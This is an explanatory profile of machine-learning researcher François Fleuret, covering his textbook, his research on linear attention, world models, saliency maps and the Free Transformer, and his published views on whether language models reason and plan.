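# François Fleuret on AGI, AI risk and the doom debate

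## Who is François Fleuret, and where has he stated his views?

François Fleuret is a computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. He is a professor at the University of Geneva and a research scientist at Meta, and he wrote a free textbook that has been downloaded more than a million times. Since the start of 2023 he has also stated his views publicly, mostly in French, on whether the programs behind chatbots reason and how dangerous they could become.

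Fleuret trained as a mathematician. He completed his doctorate in 2000 at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research, and the University of Paris VI, with a thesis on detecting faces in images. After a postdoctoral year in Chicago, a summer at EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and two years back at INRIA, he returned to EPFL in 2004 as a senior researcher in computer vision. From August 2007 to June 2020 he headed the machine learning group at Idiap, a research institute in Martigny. He became a full professor at the University of Geneva in July 2020 and leads its *Machine Learning Group*, which looks for methods that need less computation and fewer examples.

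In November 2024 Fleuret took a joint post at FAIR, Meta's fundamental research laboratory, while keeping his chair in Geneva. His team at FAIR is "Core Learning and Reasoning", according to his *Biography*. Both jobs were still on his home page in September 2026. A Meta employee has some stake in how the public judges AI, but Fleuret gave most of his documented opinions before he joined the company. He did have earlier ties to industry. In 2018 he co-founded Neural Concept, which sells deep learning tools for engineering design, and he chaired its board until 2021.

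Two of his grants touch on practical safety. From 2022 to 2025 he led a project on the "interpretability, safety, and efficiency" of neural networks, and from 2020 to 2024 he was co-investigator on another about meaningful human control of security systems under humanitarian law. Judging by their titles, both concern the reliability and legal control of existing systems rather than the risk of human extinction.

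### The Little Book of Deep Learning

*The Little Book of Deep Learning* (2023) is Fleuret's short introduction to deep learning for readers with a scientific or technical background. Deep learning is machine learning with programs that pass their input through a long series of simple mathematical steps, called layers, each with adjustable numbers. He laid the book out for a phone screen, and Fleuret (2023) published the 179-page, pocket-sized paperback on 30 April of that year. The PDF is free under a non-commercial licence, and the authorised paperback costs $9. Someone also sells a copied edition for $40 on Amazon and elsewhere. Stopping them would take a lawsuit, and Fleuret writes that he has "better things to do with my time".

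The first of the three parts covers foundations: what it means to train a program, and the hardware that makes training practical. The second covers the components of deep networks and how to assemble them, and the third covers applications, from recognising speech to generating text and images. Fleuret had experience teaching this material. More than 200 students took his deep learning course at EPFL in 2018 and 2019, and by 2021 the number was above 460.

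He has revised the book several times. Version 1.2, of May 2024, added a chapter called "The Compute Schism", about the gap between the few organisations that can pay to train the largest models and everyone else. For those who can't, the chapter explains how to write better instructions for a model, store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on an ordinary computer, retrain only a small add-on, or merge several existing models into one. Fleuret (2024) then drafted a companion volume on the mathematics. Version 1.3, of 12 May 2026, added a section on spreading the training of very large models over many processors. Fleuret also used language models to fix typos and phrasing in that version.

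The download figures come from Fleuret himself. In the foreword, he reports more than 500,000 in the twelve months after he announced the book on Twitter. His biography lists 600,000 by July 2024, and the book's page, which has the 2026 version, lists more than a million. Roughly half the downloads therefore came in the first year. Not everyone who downloaded the book will have read it, but the number is remarkable for a text with gradients and matrix products.

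Other practitioners have recommended the book. John Carmack, the programmer known for the video game *Doom*, wrote in December 2023 that it takes a reader from a vague understanding to the current state of practice, and that he "saw very little to quibble with" (Carmack, 2023). Two months earlier, de Nyandwi (2023), who writes about machine learning, had called it arguably one of the most concise deep learning books on the web. Both posts are only a few lines long, so they are endorsements more than reviews, though Carmack does comment on the book's accuracy.

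### How a language model works

A language model is a program that engineers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and that can write as a result. Fleuret, in *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, starts the explanation from a basic rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on to the end:

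$$P(x_1, \dots, x_T) = P(x_1) \times P(x_2 \mid x_1) \times \dots \times P(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

So a program that can estimate each of those factors can also generate text. It computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the operation on the longer text. (Strictly, the unit is the token, often a fragment of a word. "Word" will do here.)

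Training improves the estimates. The model contains a huge number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. Engineers run a passage through the model and look at the probability it gave to each word that came next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right word a one-in-two chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program uses calculus to find which small change to each parameter would lower the penalty. It makes all these changes at once and moves on to the next batch of text, typically for several million rounds. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next word is already in it.

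Predicting the next word can require knowledge of the world. To predict the word after "The capital of Japan is", a model must have stored some geography. To continue another of Fleuret's examples, "because her puppy was sick, Jane was", it must know how people feel about their dogs. Models trained this way can also translate or answer questions. Researchers call abilities that appear without direct training emergent properties.

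Most language models are transformers, a neural network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its central operation, attention, lets each word draw information from other words in the text. The network computes three lists of numbers for every word: a query, a key and a value. It compares one word's query with the keys of the others, turns the degrees of match into weights that sum to one, and gives that word the weighted average of all the values. In "the cat slept because it was tired", the position of "it" might collect most of its information from "cat". GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and a stack of 96 blocks, each of which runs 96 such operations in parallel. Because the network compares every query with every key, a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. One of Fleuret's best-known research papers is an attempt to avoid this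 growth in computation.

A freshly trained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with three more questions, as a web page would. To make it more useful, companies add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People write example answers or rate the model's answers, a separate network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with that network.

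The wording of a request can also matter a great deal. Fleuret illustrates this with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and a problem in which someone makes 53 pancakes, eats 5, gives away 7 and makes 26 more. When the prompt included a similar problem with only its answer, the model replied that 27 pancakes were left. When the prompt also worked through the arithmetic of that similar problem, the model wrote out 48, then 41, then 67, which is correct. Such written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. Fleuret's explanation is that each step is simpler than the whole problem, so the model captured it better in training and predicts it with less randomness. One pancake problem is only an illustration, but his explanation accounts for better answers without settling whether the model "reasons" in any richer sense.

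### AGI, existential risk and alignment

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or long-term future. Many people who think AGI would pose such a risk worry about alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the goal people intended. A slightly wrong goal that would be a nuisance in a weak system might cause irreversible harm in one that can outplan its owners.

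The public dispute over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction, known here as the doom debate, intensified in the spring of 2023. As Brookings recounts in *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with such risks, asked AI laboratories in March to pause their giant experiments. Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement beginning "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". *The Little Book* came out between the March request and this statement.

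Fleuret discusses none of this in the book. The index has no entry for AGI, alignment, risk or safety. In the closing chapter, "The Missing Bits", he lists important topics he skipped to keep the book short, all technical, such as older network designs and networks for graph-shaped data. The phrase "artificial general intelligence" appears only in the bibliography, in the title of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Bubeck and colleagues on early experiments with the language model GPT-4. He comes closest to alignment in the paragraphs on human feedback, which he added in September 2023. Even there, he treats the problem as statistical, saying that the model needs correcting because novels, encyclopedias and forum posts do not read like a helpful conversation.

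Two phrases hint at an opinion. In the foreword, Fleuret credits large language models with "general proto-reasoning capabilities", and in the chapter on text generation he writes that a careful prompt can bring out abilities that "appear eerily close to high-level reasoning". Although he hedges with "proto" and "appear", he is clearly impressed. Both phrases remain in the May 2026 version, but they may not be a settled judgement, because the foreword is still dated May 2024 and he may simply not have revised it.

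### Where he has spoken

Fleuret has given his opinions mostly in the press. The earliest of the main texts is a January 2023 column in the Swiss daily *Le Temps*, published two months before the call for a pause, when ChatGPT was still new to the general public. Two long interviews followed, one in the magazine *Nota* in the summer of 2023, soon after the extinction statement, and one in *Campus*, the magazine of the University of Geneva, in December 2024, a month after he started at Meta. Slides from lectures he gave in 2023 and 2024 fill in some of the argument, but they are terse and leave out what he said aloud. All of these sources are in French, so any English wording is a translation.

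Fleuret has also made three on-air appearances listed on the *François Fleuret* page of the Swiss site Avis d'expert‧e‧s. They were on AI leaving the laboratory (15 February 2023), ten years of artificial intelligence (27 March 2023) and AI's worldwide deployment (11 February 2025). The titles are broad, and none of them mentions AGI or extinction.

Fleuret's interest in the wider questions about AI predates ChatGPT. In 2015 he took part in a public debate in Lausanne titled "L'Humain est-il machine ou esprit ?" (is the human being machine or spirit?). He advised a workshop on the risks of deepfakes in 2019, and in 2021 he taught an introductory course on AI to members of the Swiss parliament. His curriculum vitae lists these activities but not the positions he took.

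Fleuret also posts on X, formerly Twitter, as @francoisfleuret. Anything he has posted there about AGI or AI risk cannot currently be documented, since no newspaper, archive or blog is known to reproduce it. This gap matters because people are often blunter in posts than in edited interviews, and they change their minds there first. Searches for Fleuret's views on AGI also often bring up François Chollet, a different French AI researcher with his own views.

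The record is also sparser for recent years, when it would be most useful. His last long interview is two years old, and the models he discussed in it are several generations behind those of late 2026.

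## What has his research shown about how AI systems work?

Four of Fleuret's research projects are useful background to his opinions because they deal with how networks handle long texts, learn to act, arrive at an answer and choose what to write. None of the papers takes a position on AGI or human extinction. Fleuret did the fourth project alone, but much of the credit for the first three belongs to Angelos Katharopoulos, Vincent Micheli, Eloi Alonso and Suraj Srinivas, who led or co-led them and whose doctorates he supervised.

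### Attention at a lower cost

With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) avoided this quadratic growth by changing how the network measures the match between a query and a key.

Write $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ for the query, key and value of word number $i$. Attention gives that word a weighted average of the values so far:

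$$V'_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} \text{sim}(Q_i, K_j)\, V_j}{\sum_{j \le i} \text{sim}(Q_i, K_j)}$$

In an ordinary transformer, the similarity is the exponential of the product of query and key (the "softmax"). The exponential mixes the two together, so the network has to compute it separately for every pair of words. Katharopoulos and colleagues used $\phi(Q_i)^\top \phi(K_j)$ instead, where $\phi$ is a feature map, a fixed function that transforms each query and each key on its own. Since $\phi(Q_i)$ is the same in every term of the sum, it can move outside:

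$$V'_i = \frac{\phi(Q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(Q_i)^\top Z_i}, \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(K_i) V_i^\top, \qquad Z_i = Z_{i-1} + \phi(K_i)$$

$S$ is a table of numbers and $Z$ is a list, and neither grows with the length of the text. For each new word, the network updates both by addition and can then discard the word's key and value. The feature map in the experiments turns a positive number $x$ into $x+1$ and a negative one into $e^x$, which keeps all the weights positive. No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly, so linear attention is a different model that has to be trained separately and will not give the same answers as an ordinary transformer.

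If queries, keys and values have 32 entries each, as in the paper's image experiments, ordinary attention takes about $N^2 \times 32$ operations for a text of $N$ words, and linear attention about $N \times 32^2$, leaving out constant factors. For 1,000 words, that is 32 million operations versus 1 million. For 10,000 words, it is 3.2 billion versus 10 million, so the advantage grows from about 31-fold to about 310-fold. Linear attention also saves more memory as the text gets longer. Its running sums take 1,056 numbers at either length, while the stored keys and values of an ordinary transformer take 64,000 numbers for the shorter text and 640,000 for the longer one.

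The paper's title refers to recurrent neural networks (RNNs), an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory. The equations above show that a transformer layer that only looks backwards is also an RNN, with $S$ and $Z$ as its memory. Researchers had previously regarded transformers as a fundamentally different approach.

The best-known measurement comes from image generation, where the team trained transformers to produce small colour photographs pixel by pixel. The linear version generated 17.85 images a second and the ordinary one 0.004, a factor of 4,462. This factor overstates the linear version's advantage because the ordinary transformer recomputed all its keys and values for every new pixel. When the team stored them for reuse, as is now standard in language models, the factor fell to about 56. Much of the remaining advantage came from the linear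 model's small state, which leaves enough memory to generate many images at once. For a single image on a graphics processor, the linear model took 61 seconds and the ordinary one with stored keys and values took 70.

The linear model was slightly less accurate than ordinary attention on handwritten digits and slightly more accurate on the photographs, though it had made three times as many passes through the photographs in the same week of training. In speech recognition, it got 8.08% of the phonemes wrong, against 5.12% for ordinary attention. A likely explanation is that a fixed-size summary cannot keep every moment of a recording distinct.

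More recent designs such as MiniMax-01 and Qwen3-Next, two Chinese open-weight models from 2025, use later variants of linear attention in most layers and a form of ordinary attention in the rest.

### Agents that practise inside a simulator

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour to collect more rewards. This usually takes a huge amount of practice. Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022) point out in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* that OpenAI's agent for the video game *Dota 2* needed thousands of years of play. Robots can't practise for that long, and an untrained one might injure somebody, as the three mention in their ethics statement. They had their agent practise instead in a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions.

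Their system, IRIS, repeats three steps. First, the agent plays the real game while the program records the frames, actions and rewards. The world model then trains on everything recorded so far. Finally, the agent practises inside the world model, which researchers call practising "in imagination". The agent improves only through this practice, and returns to the real game only to collect more recordings.

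The world model in IRIS works much like a language model. One network compresses each frame into a handful of tokens from a vocabulary it has learned. A transformer takes the tokens and actions so far and predicts the tokens of the next frame one at a time, along with the reward and whether the game is over. After training on 120 games of *Pong*, the model reproduced a recorded rally pixel for pixel, including the change on the scoreboard, from the rally's first two frames and the list of actions. Starting from one frame of *Kung Fu Master* with no enemies in view, it generated different opponents each time.

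Micheli and colleagues tested IRIS on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games in which the agent may take only 100,000 actions per game, about two hours of play. Atari agents usually get 500 times as much. The score puts random play at 0 and human players at 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

IRIS averaged 1.046, just above the human level of 1, but a few very high scores pulled that average up. It scored about 2.8 in *Breakout* and about 0.05 in *Frostbite*, and it beat the human players in 10 of the 26 games. Its interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results, was 0.501. EfficientZero, a rival system that searches through possible future moves before it acts, had already averaged 1.943.

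In *Frostbite*, where the agent failed, a player has to build an igloo and then walk back to it from the bottom of the screen to leave the first level. An untrained agent almost never does this by chance, so the recordings hardly ever showed the second level. The world model therefore could not simulate that level, and the agent could not practise it. Micheli and colleagues call this a "double exploration problem" because the agent has to find something new in the real game before the world model can learn it, and then find it again inside the simulation.

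Another weakness was that compressing images into tokens can lose visual detail. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, dropped the tokens and predicted the images directly. Their system, DIAMOND, uses diffusion, the method behind many image generators. During training, the program adds noise to a real frame, and the network learns to recover the clean frame from the noisy one, the preceding frames and the actions. To simulate play, the network starts each new frame from pure noise and cleans it up in three steps.

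One step was enough in *Breakout*, where the next frame follows almost entirely from the last. *Boxing* needed several because the opponent is unpredictable, and a single step produced a blurry average of the opponent's possible positions. With several steps, the network generated just one of those positions. The agent's own boxer was sharp either way, since the network had the agent's action as an input.

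DIAMOND needs 3 network passes per frame where IRIS needs 16, and it made fewer visual mistakes. In *Asterix*, IRIS sometimes turned an enemy into a reward between frames, then back again. Only a few pixels change, but an agent trained in such a simulation gets contradictory signals about what to avoid.

| | Human players | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 1.000 | 1.046 | 1.459 |
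| Interquartile mean | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.641 |
| Games above human level | – | 10 of 26 | 11 of 26 |
| *Asterix* (points) | 8,503 | 854 | 3,699 |
| *Breakout* (points) | 30.5 | 83.7 | 132.5 |
| *Road Runner* (points) | 7,845 | 9,615 | 20,673 |
| *Battle Zone* (points) | 37,188 | 13,074 | 4,702 |
| *Demon Attack* (points) | 1,971 | 2,034 | 288 |

The gains vary widely between games, as the last two rows show, and are largest where small details matter. The two agents are similar, so the better simulator probably explains the gains. In 2024, DIAMOND had the best mean score of any agent trained entirely in a world model, but EfficientZero and another system, BBF, did better on the benchmark overall.

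The team also trained a larger version of the simulator, with no agent, on 87 hours of recorded play from the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. People could play inside it with a keyboard and mouse, at ten frames a second on a consumer graphics card. When a player approached a wall, the simulator sometimes lost track of the scene and generated a different part of the map. It also let players jump again in mid-air, because people rarely try this in the real game and the recordings held too few examples of a second jump having no effect. As with *Frostbite*, the model failed where it had little training data, and an agent trained in such a simulator would learn its errors as if they were rules of the game. Alonso and colleagues expected more data and larger models to fix many of these problems, but not its short memory.

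### Tracing an answer back to its parts

Finding out why a network gave a particular answer is harder than checking a world model against the real game. Fleuret has said publicly that trained models cannot be understood. In 2019 he worked on a limited version of this problem, for networks that classify images.

The usual tool was the saliency map, a picture that gives each pixel a score for its importance. The simplest kind uses the gradient, meaning how much the output would change if the pixel changed slightly. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, showed what such a map leaves out. They considered ReLU networks, which replace negative numbers with zero between layers. These networks also contain biases, constants that the network adds at each layer whatever the input. The output $f$ for an input $x$ and biases $b$ splits exactly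 into two parts:

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f(x;b)^\top x + \nabla_b f(x;b)^\top b$$

The first part multiplies each input by its gradient, and the second does the same for each bias. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the inputs times their gradients add up to the output. Biases fit the same rule if one treats them as the weights of extra inputs that always equal 1.

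In the tiny network $f(x) = a - \text{ReLU}(b - x)$, where the biases $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, the input $x = 2$ gives an output of 1. A small change in $x$ doesn't change the output, so a gradient map marks the only input as irrelevant and leaves the output unexplained. The full decomposition assigns the whole output to the bias $a$. In an image network, the bias terms belong to neurons that respond to patches of the picture, so they can show that a wheel matters even when no single pixel of it does.

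Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a saliency map cannot, in general, do two desirable things at once: account for the network's whole output, and stay the same wherever the network applies the same linear formula. A linear formula with $D$ inputs has $D$ weights plus a constant, and $D$ pixel scores cannot record $D+1$ numbers. The limit doesn't apply to the full decomposition, which has more entries than there are pixels. It does apply to their FullGrad map, which merges all those entries into one map.

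Srinivas and Fleuret tested FullGrad in two ways. In the first, they blackened the pixels that each method ranked as least important in ImageNet photographs, and FullGrad's choices changed the network's output least. In the second, they removed the pixels ranked as most important from every image in a smaller collection and retrained the network, and its accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad's choices. They acknowledge that neither test is conclusive, because black pixels create artificial edges and a retrained network can pick up clues from where the gaps are. The version of FullGrad that did best in these tests did poorly on a third, which involved deleting pixels to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. They raised the possibility that interpretability is achievable "only in a narrow and specific sense". All of this work concerned image classifiers far smaller than today's language models.

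### Hidden choices in text generation

The most recent of the four projects is about language models. In an ordinary transformer, the only random choices are the words themselves. In *The Free Transformer*, Fleuret (2025) gives the example of a model that writes positive and negative film reviews. The model can't choose which kind to write before it starts. It generates the review word by word and infers the kind from the words it has already generated. Once the first few words lean negative, its internal computation may well represent the review as negative, but that representation follows from the words and did not guide the first of them. This bears on whether language models plan ahead, a subject on which Fleuret has changed his mind.

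His second example shows why it might matter. Suppose a hidden coin flip selects 1 or 0, and each symbol in a sequence copies the result with a 10% chance of error. A program that has the coin's value only has to write that value with probability 0.9. A program without it must keep estimating the coin from the symbols so far. The probability that it writes a 1 next is 0.5 at the start, 0.82 after one 1 and about 0.89 after two. If the second symbol is an erroneous 0, the probability returns to 0.5. Both programs produce sequences with the same probabilities, but the second does a more complicated calculation, and a few wrong symbols can distort its estimate. Fleuret suggests that this could be a fundamental weakness when a model works out of distribution, meaning on material unlike its training examples.

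The Free Transformer supplies the missing coin flips by adding a random number between 0 and 65,535 for each token halfway through the model's layers, which the remaining layers can use. The numbers mean nothing at first. To make them useful, Fleuret trained the model as a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder summarises an example and a decoder reconstructs it. The encoder sees the complete text and picks numbers that help the decoder predict it. For example, it might always pick numbers from the same group for negative reviews, and the decoder would learn to associate that group with them. After training, the model writes new text without the encoder and draws the numbers at random.

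The danger is cheating. An encoder with access to the whole text could simply pass the answers along, and the decoder would then be useless without it. Fleuret therefore added a penalty to the training:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\Big(0,\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(Q(Z_t \mid S)\,\|\,P(Z_t)\big) - \kappa\Big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's choice of the hidden number $Z_t$ departs from a random draw, and so how much it reveals about the text $S$. Training penalizes only divergence above an allowance, $\kappa$. Fleuret first tested different allowances on a small model trained on lines of underscores, each with a block of eight identical letters somewhere in it. With an allowance of 1/64 of a bit per token, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. With 1/8 of a bit, the hidden numbers determined where the block went, which was the kind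 of advance decision he wanted. With 8 bits, they encoded the entire line, and the model wrote garbage when it had to work without the encoder.

He then trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, at a cost of about 3% more computation than the ordinary version. The slides of a talk, also titled *The Free Transformer*, include a second run with a larger allowance. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

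| Test | Ordinary transformer | Half a bit per token | One bit per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 26.8 | 29.9 | 26.2 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 42.8 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| MMLU (many academic subjects) | 59.2 | 62.3 | 60.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.7 | 74.8 | 71.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 72.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 47.3 | 46.3 | 46.1 |

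With half a bit, scores improved on the first five tests and barely changed on most of the others in the paper. Some of the gains were only about one percentage point, and scores fluctuated during training, so the final scores alone would be weak evidence. But the half-bit model also did better on all five tests when scores were averaged over the last third of training, which is a steadier measure. Fleuret had kept the training settings that suited the ordinary transformer, which if anything put his own model at a disadvantage. The one-bit model gained more than the half-bit model in mathematics and slightly more on MBPP, but scored just below the ordinary transformer on HumanEval+.

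Fleuret compares the method to chain of thought, which reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning. His model makes its extra choices in hidden numbers instead of words, and learns to make them during ordinary training. The comparison is limited because a random choice made in advance is not a sequence of steps towards a solution, and his benchmarks did not include a reasoning model. He thinks combining the two methods is promising. In the slides, he says that his method "seems to work" and that it is unclear how well it will work at very large scale.

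## Does he think language models reason, and how near does he think AGI is?

Fleuret thinks language models do something close to reasoning. In January 2023 he described them in a way that suggested they could barely reason, but he had changed his mind by that summer. He is much less forthcoming about AGI.

### Planning

Fleuret's view changed first on planning. In his *Le Temps* column *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, Fleuret (2023) wrote that a language model just embroiders, one word after another, with no goal and no plan. He said that its only mental state is the text it has written so far, and that when it writes the truth, as it often does, this is a side effect of imitating text. He granted that the imitation takes a lot of knowledge, but he thought these models only seem to think.

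Half a year later he took part of this back. In Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes*, an interview from the summer of 2023, he brought up the column himself and said that a few experiments of his own had shown that a model already anticipates later words while it computes the next one. Engineers train it to predict only the next word, but looking further ahead turns out to be an efficient way to do that. He didn't say which model he had used or what he had measured, so his experiments are weak evidence by themselves.

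The column had conflated two claims. The first is that a transformer carries nothing from one word to the next except the text and whatever it can compute from the text. This is true of an ordinary transformer, and Fleuret later tried to remove this limitation with the Free Transformer. The second claim, that the model has no plan, doesn't follow from the first. A chess player who walks up to a half-finished game can plan from the position on the board without knowing the earlier moves. Similarly, a computation on the text so far can include a guess about where the text is going.

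Whether models really do this is an empirical question. A model's internal state might contain information about later words because the model is preparing for them, or only because information that helps with the present word also helps with later ones. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to separate the two by training models in a way that did not reward preparation. They found clear signs of preparation on an artificial task that required it. On ordinary text, small models trained this way did only slightly worse than normally trained ones, which suggests that small models don't normally prepare much. Larger models prepared more. Fleuret's unpublished experiments could have detected either effect.

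The best evidence for his correction came from Anthropic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal features while it wrote rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

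When the researchers changed the planned word, the rest of the line changed to suit it, so the link between the two is more than a correlation. The sentence in *Le Temps* was therefore wrong, at least for that model. But rhyme is a favourable case for planning, because the form fixes the place of the last word and leaves only a few candidates for it, and the model only has to plan one line ahead. The result doesn't show that a model has planned a whole essay when it starts writing.

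### The blozufs and the flurbs

Fleuret's main evidence on whether language models reason is a game he was playing with ChatGPT at the time. He invented words so that the program could not have a ready-made answer. In the version he gave to Nota, animals called bruixes hunt and eat blozufs. Flurbs are bigger than bruixes and can easily kill them when angry, but don't particularly hunt them. The question is why blozufs often stay close to herds of flurbs.

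ChatGPT replied that it had no data on these fictional animals, but that the blozufs might be using the flurbs for protection, since predators such as bruixes would be less of a threat there. Fleuret commented that examples like this make it hard to claim that the program has no capacity for reasoning.

No text in the training data discusses blozufs, so the model can't have copied the answer or relied on which words usually appear near "blozuf". It had to work out each animal's role from the puzzle's sentences and keep the three apart. It also had to fill in two facts that the answer needs but Fleuret never gave, that bruixes avoid flurbs and that flurbs leave blozufs alone.

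But only the names are new. "Hunt", "bigger", "kill" and "herds" are ordinary words, and small animals that shelter beside large ones are a familiar theme in writing about nature. A model could produce the same reply by matching the puzzle to that theme and filling in the invented names. The question also already states that the blozufs stay near the flurbs, so the model only has to supply a reason. One could reasonably call this matching a kind of reasoning (people do a lot of it), but it is weaker than working out consequences from premises.

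Changing the facts would help to tell them apart. If flurbs also ate blozufs, or if bruixes were too fast for any flurb to catch, the story about protection would fail, and a model that follows the premises should drop it. Fleuret reported one success with one version, from a program that picks its words partly at random. That is fine for a magazine, and he presented it as a game, but a proper test would need many variants and a count of the failures.

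He gave another example of an emergent property. To make ChatGPT's answers more helpful, OpenAI had people rank them, almost entirely in English. The model then gave more helpful answers in French and Chinese too, so what it had learned was evidently not tied to English words. The magazine presented the choice as between a true emergent property and a mere side effect of mastering language, and reported that Fleuret leaned towards the first.

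He was much less impressed by what the models knew. He compared ChatGPT to a child whose schooling had consisted only of French lessons. The child might answer "four" when asked for two plus two, but only because the sentence had come up in class. He also compared it to a smooth talker who passes for an oil tycoon without ever having sold any oil. His view in 2023 was nearly the reverse of what people tend to expect from a computer, which is that it will be reliable on facts and hopeless at inference.

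### Writing out the steps

Fleuret begins his explanation of chain of thought in Nota with a word problem in which someone has five apples, gives two to a sister, eats one and gets one back. ChatGPT used to make mistakes on problems like this, he said, but stopped when the user added "proceed step by step".

He explained there that the instruction creates a context that influences which words the model picks. He compared it to asking for code "as if you were a very good programmer", which gives code with fewer bugs because the training data contains work by good and bad programmers and the phrase steers the model towards code that comes with approving comments. This fits with his reason in *The Little Book*, that each step is simpler than the whole problem. A few words in the request change how the model answers, and it then gets the sum right because the steps are easier.

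The much-criticised sentence about mental states is also useful here. If the text is all that the model carries forward, it retains the 3 by writing "so I have 3 left".

### Monkeys and square roots

Fleuret is blunt that none of this explains what happens inside the model. He told the magazine that training is a bit like asking billions of monkeys to write a program that computes square roots. They type at random, and someone tests each program by entering 9 to see whether it gives 3, then tries 81 and 100, and keeps a program that passes. Nobody knows why it works, but after thousands of correct answers one can be statistically confident that it will handle other numbers.

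This is a good picture of why engineers can't explain their own models, because they select a program for its results. But it is misleading about how they find that program. A billion monkeys, each making one attempt a second on a 50-key keyboard, would need about 300 million billion years to hit on one particular 20-character program. Real training is far less random, as Fleuret knows, since he says in the same interview that engineers modify the values gradually.

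The statistical confidence also depends on which numbers are tested, and his three are all perfect squares. A program that subtracts 1, then 3, then 5 and so on for as long as it can, and reports how many subtractions it made, would correctly turn 9 into 3, 81 into 9 and 100 into 10. But it would also turn 10 into 3, when the square root is about 3.16, and testing it on a thousand more perfect squares would never reveal the fault.

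### "Quasi-reasoning"

In December 2024, Monnet and Vos asked Fleuret whether ChatGPT reasons, for *Le règne de l'IA*, their special report in the Geneva magazine *Campus*. He answered that reasoning, understanding and creating are very hard to define, but that one can say ChatGPT does "quasi-reasoning". It can tell that a pizza that tastes of cardboard is bad, though it has tasted neither. When someone mentions that Marie-Alfredine's cat has died and that she is very unhappy, it treats Marie-Alfredine as a person's name, though it may never have seen the name before.

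He also retold the animal puzzle with sch-blocks, flurbs and prixes, this time with the flurbs as the prey. In the printed version, the big animals could kill the *prey* if attacked, which looks like a slip, since in 2023 they could kill the hunters. Protection is still the expected answer, although the premises now support it less well. If a model were given this version and still gave that answer, it would suggest that the model was following the familiar story.

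"Quasi" seems to refer mainly to what happens out of distribution. Fleuret says AI tools work very well on material that resembles their training data but can go extremely wrong on material that doesn't. A self-driving car may become completely disoriented behind a lorry carrying traffic lights. ChatGPT struggled badly with spoonerisms, probably, he thought, because it had never trained on them. Another likely reason is that a model receives text as fragments of words, while a spoonerism swaps individual sounds. In one of his medical examples, a program meant to detect covid in lung X-rays may instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital in the margin, if that hospital receives the severe cases.

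So a right answer can come from the wrong procedure, with the blozufs as much as with the X-rays. But he didn't present the failures as permanent. Early versions of ChatGPT accepted an old sophism: a cheap horse is rare, rare things are expensive, so a cheap horse is expensive. By late 2024, newer versions no longer did, and they worked step by step by default.

### LeCun's answer in the same issue

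The page after Fleuret's interview is devoted to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which Fleuret had joined a month before. LeCun said that to be really useful and remain under control, machines would have to understand the physical world, have a persistent memory, plan complex actions and reason. He said systems based on language models are incapable of this.

Monnet and Vos explain his objection by saying that such a system performs a fixed number of calculation steps between question and answer, however hard the problem. This is true of each word but not of the whole answer. If GPT-3 answers in one word, the question passes through its 96 blocks once. If it writes 50 words of working first, the calculation can pass through 51 × 96 = 4,896 blocks in sequence, because each new word depends on the ones before. So chain of thought lets a model use more computation on a harder problem,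 and Fleuret describes its success a few pages earlier.

LeCun and Fleuret partly meant different things by planning. LeCun means predicting the consequences of actions and choosing the actions that reach a goal. In *Nota*, Fleuret had credited the Go program AlphaGo with something like this, because its designers built it to imagine possible futures and pick the best. He said ChatGPT does not work that way, and claimed only that it anticipates its own next words. Fleuret, who had supervised work on world models himself, also does not seem hostile to LeCun's alternative of training systems on images and video until they can predict how the world will respond.

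LeCun, however, denied outright that language models reason, while Fleuret said they do, with qualifications. Alexandre Pouget, a Geneva neuroscientist who appears in the same issue, listed reasoning and long-term planning among the last areas where humans were ahead, and thought AI would probably catch up eventually.

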